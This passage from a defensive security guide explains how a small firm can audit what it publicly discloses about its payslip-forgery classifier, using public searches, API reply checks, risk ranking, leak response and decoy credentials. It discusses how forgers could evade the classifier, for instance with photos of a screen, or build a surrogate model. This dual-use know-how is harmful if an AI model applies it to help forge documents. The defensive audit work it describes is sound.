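Someone without internal access then spends two days collecting everything public about the firm. A contractor is the best choice, because employees already know how the system works and can't easily judge what a stranger could deduce. If the firm can't afford one, a salesperson with a personal laptop will do, as long as they log out of every company account. The search needs a time limit because it has no natural end, and the firm can compare two audits only if both searchers had the same amount of time.

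Code usually takes longest to search. The searcher checks the same places Wiz did, including the programmers' personal repositories. Outsiders already do some of this on a large scale. Datadog Security Labs tracked campaigns that sent GitHub bulk queries about organisations, their members and their repositories. Datadog says such mapping rarely gives access by itself, but some of the campaigns used other people's access tokens.

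The searcher should also check the live website, because a scan of the source code can miss keys that the build process inserts later. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined about 10 million websites as a browser would load them and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% were only in the bundled files produced for release, and 16% came from other companies' scripts. The searcher can check the firm's site the same way by loading it, saving every file the browser receives and scanning those files for keys.

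Most alarms from such a scan will be false. The scanner that Demir and colleagues used flagged about 2 million possible keys, but only 0.09% of them worked. The rate was so low mainly because the scanner's pattern for GitHub keys also matched harmless identifiers. Results were better for keys with a more distinctive format, such as Stripe keys, where 42% of those flagged worked.

The team spends the remaining hours reviewing talks, patents, job advertisements, model pages and customers' case studies. Public registers of web certificates are also worth checking because they list the names of a company's servers, and a name like "payslip-test" may lead to a forgotten machine.

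If the searcher finds a key, they should not try it and should tell its owner at once. They should note where they found each item and how long it took. They finish by writing a one-page description of the system as they now understand it. For the invented firm, that page combines the base model's name from a talk with the required picture size from the API's public documentation. Together, the two facts would let a forger start building a surrogate, though their owners had considered each one harmless.

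### One day: record complete API replies

The API engineer lists the fields that each kind of caller may receive and how precise each value may be. The firm has five kinds of caller: strangers, trial users, paying customers, resellers and its own support engineers. A script then sends 12 requests as each kind, one with an ordinary payslip and 11 with something wrong, such as a damaged file. It saves all 60 replies in full, including the technical headers that most programs never display.

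The comparison is a subtraction:

findings = fields returned − fields permitted

This is the allowlist idea again, so any field that a software update adds will show up as a finding. These are the invented results for a trial user:

| What came back | Permitted for a trial user |
|---|---|
| Verdict: "altered" | Yes |
| Score: 0.913427 | Only "high", "medium" or "low" |
| Position of the suspicious area | No |
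| Header with the classifier's internal name | No |
| Header with the processing time | No |
| For a damaged file, a file path and a library version | Only a general message and a reference number |

The hardest decision is whether to show the position of the suspicious area. A lender's staff need it to check the document themselves, but a forger with a free trial could correct that spot and try again. The NCSC advises matching detail to the user's role and making the default setting safe, so the firm could give new accounts only the verdict and show the position to customers it has vetted. This won't stop a dishonest employee at a lender, because they have a genuine customer's role.

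### Half a day: rank the findings

The audit has produced more findings than the firm can fix in a week. Two people independently score each finding from 1 to 5 on three criteria, then discuss any scores that differ by more than a point.

- *Exposure* (E) is what the finding gives away, from a minor detail (1) to access to the firm's systems or data (5).
- *Readiness* (R) is how little else an attacker would need, from a great deal (1) to nothing (5).
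- *Effort* (F) is the work needed for a proper fix, from less than a day (1) to months (5).

The risk is E × R, and the priority is the risk divided by the effort. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Finding | E | R | Risk | F | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live key to the document store in the website's JavaScript | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Public demo's log shows payslips that visitors uploaded | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
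| Retired classifier's weights at an open web address | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Trial users get exact scores | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Slides say the classifier misses photographs of a screen | 4 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Error message gives a file path and a library version | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Job advertisement names the firm's database software | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Talk and model card name the base model | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |

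Dividing risk by effort can rank a serious finding too low if it takes a long time to fix. A forger who has seen the slides only has to photograph a fake payslip on a monitor to fool the model, but this finding ranks level with a file path because the firm would need months to collect such photographs and retrain. The firm adds a rule that any finding with a risk of 20 or more gets at least a temporary fix straight away. In this case, a person checks every picture that looks like a photograph of a screen until the retrained model is ready.

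The priority scores are rough guesses, so a difference of a point or two means little. They mainly keep the team from starting with whatever is most embarrassing or most interesting to fix. Marshall and colleagues instead rate types of attack, and call tricking a classifier into giving a chosen answer "critical". By that standard, several findings in the table would tie for first, since the disclosed scores, slides and old weights could all help with such an attack.

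### Why the key comes first and the base model's name can stay

The live key opens the store that holds the training documents and current weights, so an attacker who used it would have little need for most of the other findings. The firm should revoke it without waiting for the ranking meeting, because revoking it takes minutes.

Strangers may find an exposed key very quickly. Researchers for *Gone in 60 seconds*, by the security company ThreatDown, left decoy credentials in many public places, and someone tried one from the npm registry in under a minute. ThreatDown takes the speed as evidence that criminals scan constantly. A test described by the SANS Internet Storm Center gives some reason to doubt this. Decoy Amazon cloud keys set off alarms within minutes of appearing on GitHub, but almost all the attempts to use them came from a single company. The owner of a real key can't tell who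 found it first, so the advice is the same either way.

Some live keys deserve less than a 5 for exposure. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) recommends judging a key by whether it works, what it unlocks and how much it permits. A key that could only add entries to the firm's visitor statistics might have an exposure of 1, for a risk of 5.

Hiding the base model's name would achieve little, because the talk is online and the licence requires the name on the model card. The NCSC's 2022 guidance allows a team to confirm that it uses an open model if a risk assessment shows that the risk is acceptable to the team. The firm's assessment should include a test in which engineers submit 200 fake payslips to the classifier before and after altering them using only the public base model. If 6 get through before the alterations and 9 after, the firm can reasonably accept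 that, record the decision and repeat the test with the next version.

If 120 had got through, the exposure might be 5 and the readiness 4, giving a risk of 20. The firm would then need to change the classifier or add another check, such as a call to the employer.

### The NCSC's review before publication

An audit finds information a team has already disclosed. To catch new disclosures, the NCSC recommends a release review of marketing material, privacy policies, academic papers and contributions to open-source software. Privacy policies are worth reviewing because they often state what data a company collects and which suppliers process it.

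The NCSC wants views from machine-learning staff, security staff, software developers and non-technical people who know the subject. At the invented firm, that could be an engineer, whoever handles security and a former loan officer, who would know which details a forger could use. They consider four questions:

1. Have attackers or researchers used this kind of information before, for example in the Proofpoint and GPT-2 cases in ATLAS?
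2. Does it make a known weakness in the firm's own system easier to exploit?
3. How will publishing it benefit the firm, the system or the wider community?
4. Is the message worth the possible harm to security?

Suppose the head of sales submits a case study about a letting agency. The draft names the base model, says the agency checks 4,000 payslips a week and adds that the classifier caught every forgery except photographs of screens. The reviewers keep the base model's name, which is already public, and the number of payslips, if the agency agrees. They cut the exception because forgers could use it to evade the classifier and readers don't need it to understand the product. The account manager tells the agency about the exception privately, because the agency needs to know.

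The review works only if people submit their material. The NCSC therefore wants everyone involved in publishing, including non-technical staff, to know what needs a review and how to get one. For staff who don't know machine learning, a page of examples of what to submit, such as an accuracy figure or a screenshot of an internal tool, would probably be enough.

The guidance doesn't cover who decides when reviewers disagree or how long a review should take. A small firm should settle both beforehand, perhaps by giving the head of engineering the final word and promising an answer within two days, or staff will start to avoid the process. The NCSC also advises considering where a model may be used in future, because a talk about a research prototype may seem harmless at the time but help attackers once the prototype becomes a product.

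### Retired models and data

The open web address in the ranking dates from a pilot project that ended two years ago. Teams easily overlook such leftovers because nobody works on them any more. The NCSC points out that a model represents its training data, so an outsider could still use an old model to learn about that data. It recommends recording each model's expected lifespan with the model, then destroying or archiving the model when that time is up. Copies on customers' own devices need particular care.

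Deleting all the retired classifier's files at once may be a mistake. Someone who lost a flat because the classifier rejected a genuine payslip might complain a year later, and the firm would need the old weights and logs to explain the decision. It could keep one copy in a restricted archive with a deletion date and delete the rest. It also has to assume that someone downloaded the weights while they were public. Because the retired and current classifiers probably share much of their behaviour, the firm's engineers should test the current one with attacks prepared on the old one.

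### Why MITRE recommends saying less

MITRE's advice in ATLAS is simpler and stricter than the NCSC's. MITRE advises organisations to limit technical descriptions and the release of data, architectures and checkpoints that resemble those in use. It also suggests withholding researchers' names, office locations and department structures, from which an attacker might infer technical details.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Search Open Technical Databases* (2020), an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, covers searches of public records such as domain registrations, certificates and the results of network scans. These searches are hard to detect, and hard to prevent because they take place outside the victim's systems. MITRE therefore recommends reducing the amount and sensitivity of what outsiders can find, and watching for later stages of an attack, such as the first break-in.

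The argument is sound, but it doesn't follow that every fact is worth hiding. A firm of 14 people that never names its engineers will find it harder to hire, publish and win customers' trust, and an attacker gains little from a name alone. The NCSC's approach of weighing the benefit of each release suits a small company better, except for details that no intended reader needs, such as the processing time in a header.

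### What to do after a leak

The firm should assume that someone has copied whatever was exposed. It should therefore revoke the key in the website's JavaScript first, as with any leaked key, even if this takes the demo down for an hour.

While the web developer sets up a more limited key on the server, the operations engineer checks who used the old one. Saved copies of the website show that the key had been public for seven months, but the document store keeps its access records for only 90 days. Those records show nothing suspicious, but they don't cover about the first four months, so the firm can't tell its customers that nobody took their documents. It should get legal advice on whom it must inform, and keep access records for longer.

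A team should save its logs before it starts to clean up, because evidence can disappear quickly. In April 2025, an attacker who broke into the software company Grafana Labs deleted their own copy of the code and the records of the automated jobs they had used. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the company responded by disabling the affected jobs, replacing every exposed credential, scanning its repositories with three tools and reviewing its access logs.

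If a classifier's weights or a description of its weakness leak, the firm has to make that information less useful to attackers by retraining the classifier or adding a check that doesn't depend on it. If personal documents leak, the firm can only warn the people affected and help them watch for fraud.

The NCSC recommends giving researchers a contact for reporting weaknesses and permission to publish what they find. A company can put the contact address in a *security.txt* file, which has a standard place on its website. Demir and colleagues looked for these files when they reported exposed keys. If a company had none, they could only try general addresses.

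### Decoy credentials

A team can catch an intruder trying out stolen keys by planting a *honeytoken*, also called a canary token, which is a fake credential or file that raises an alarm when used. The team creates a realistic key that opens nothing valuable, leaves it where an intruder would look, and has a monitoring service report every attempt to use it. Zeltser notes in a guide to planting honeytokens that these alarms are much more likely to matter than ordinary security warnings, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key.

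A decoy key for Amazon's cloud revealed the intrusion at Grafana Labs. The attacker stole a batch of secrets and ran TruffleHog, a common scanning tool, to see which ones worked. Testing the decoy key set off an alarm, and Grafana reports that it contained the intrusion within minutes. The company had put one decoy at the organisation level and a different one in each repository, so the alarm also showed where the attacker had got in.

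The invented firm could start with three decoys, one each in its private code, build system and document store. Each should be different and have an ordinary name. The firm should set one off on purpose to check that the alarm reaches someone. It should also tell staff that decoys exist, because Grafana's employees triggered several by accident. However, telling staff makes it harder to catch a dishonest colleague. The firm should avoid putting decoys in public repositories, where harmless scanners would often set them off.

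Attackers can recognise some decoys. Grafana says it pays for a commercial decoy service partly because TruffleHog identifies some free decoys without testing them. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to generate more convincing decoys, argues that a key with a generic user name and a common server region looks fake to a skilled attacker because nothing connects it to the organisation. Teams can learn which decoys are tempting before a break-in. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire that shows people what an attacker would see, such as a list of files with decoys among them, to measure which ones they would go for.

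The NCSC tested decoys with 121 British organisations and 14 suppliers. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* describes the results so far as positive but reports a warning about a false sense of security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the organisations found it hard to measure what the decoys achieved. A decoy raises an alarm only after an intruder has got hold of something, and a lack of alarms doesn't rule out a break-in because the intruder may have ignored the decoy.

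### When to repeat the audit

Different parts of the audit should run on different schedules. If leaks begin at random times and the team checks every T days, a leaked key stays exposed for T/2 days on average before a check finds it. That is about six months with a yearly check and half a day with a daily one. Secret scans should run automatically every day and before each release. The team should test API replies with every new version of the classifier or the serving software.

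The two-day search from outside takes too long to run that often. Once or twice a year seems reasonable for a small firm, with an extra search after a leak, a merger or the launch of a new product. No study establishes the best interval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises recording how often to review each model, dataset and system prompt, but doesn't suggest an interval. If a channel's owner leaves the company, the channel needs a new owner on the list that day.

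### Whether audits work

No published study appears to have measured whether teams that audit their disclosures suffer fewer attacks. The nearest evidence comes from Demir and colleagues, who emailed the owners of the keys they found. Those keys had been public for an average of 12 months, but about half disappeared from the websites within two weeks of the emails. Some might have disappeared anyway, since the study had no comparison group of owners who weren't warned, and removing a key from a website only partly fixes the problem.

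Keys that are left alone tend to keep working. In January 2026, GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 were still valid, down from nearly 70% a year earlier, so owners had disabled fewer than one in ten of the remaining keys in that year. The comparison with keys whose owners were warned is rough, because these were different keys in different places, but it suggests that many owners will act on a specific warning about a problem they would otherwise have left alone for years. An internal audit might do better than a stranger's email, because the warning goes to a named person who is expected to deal with it.
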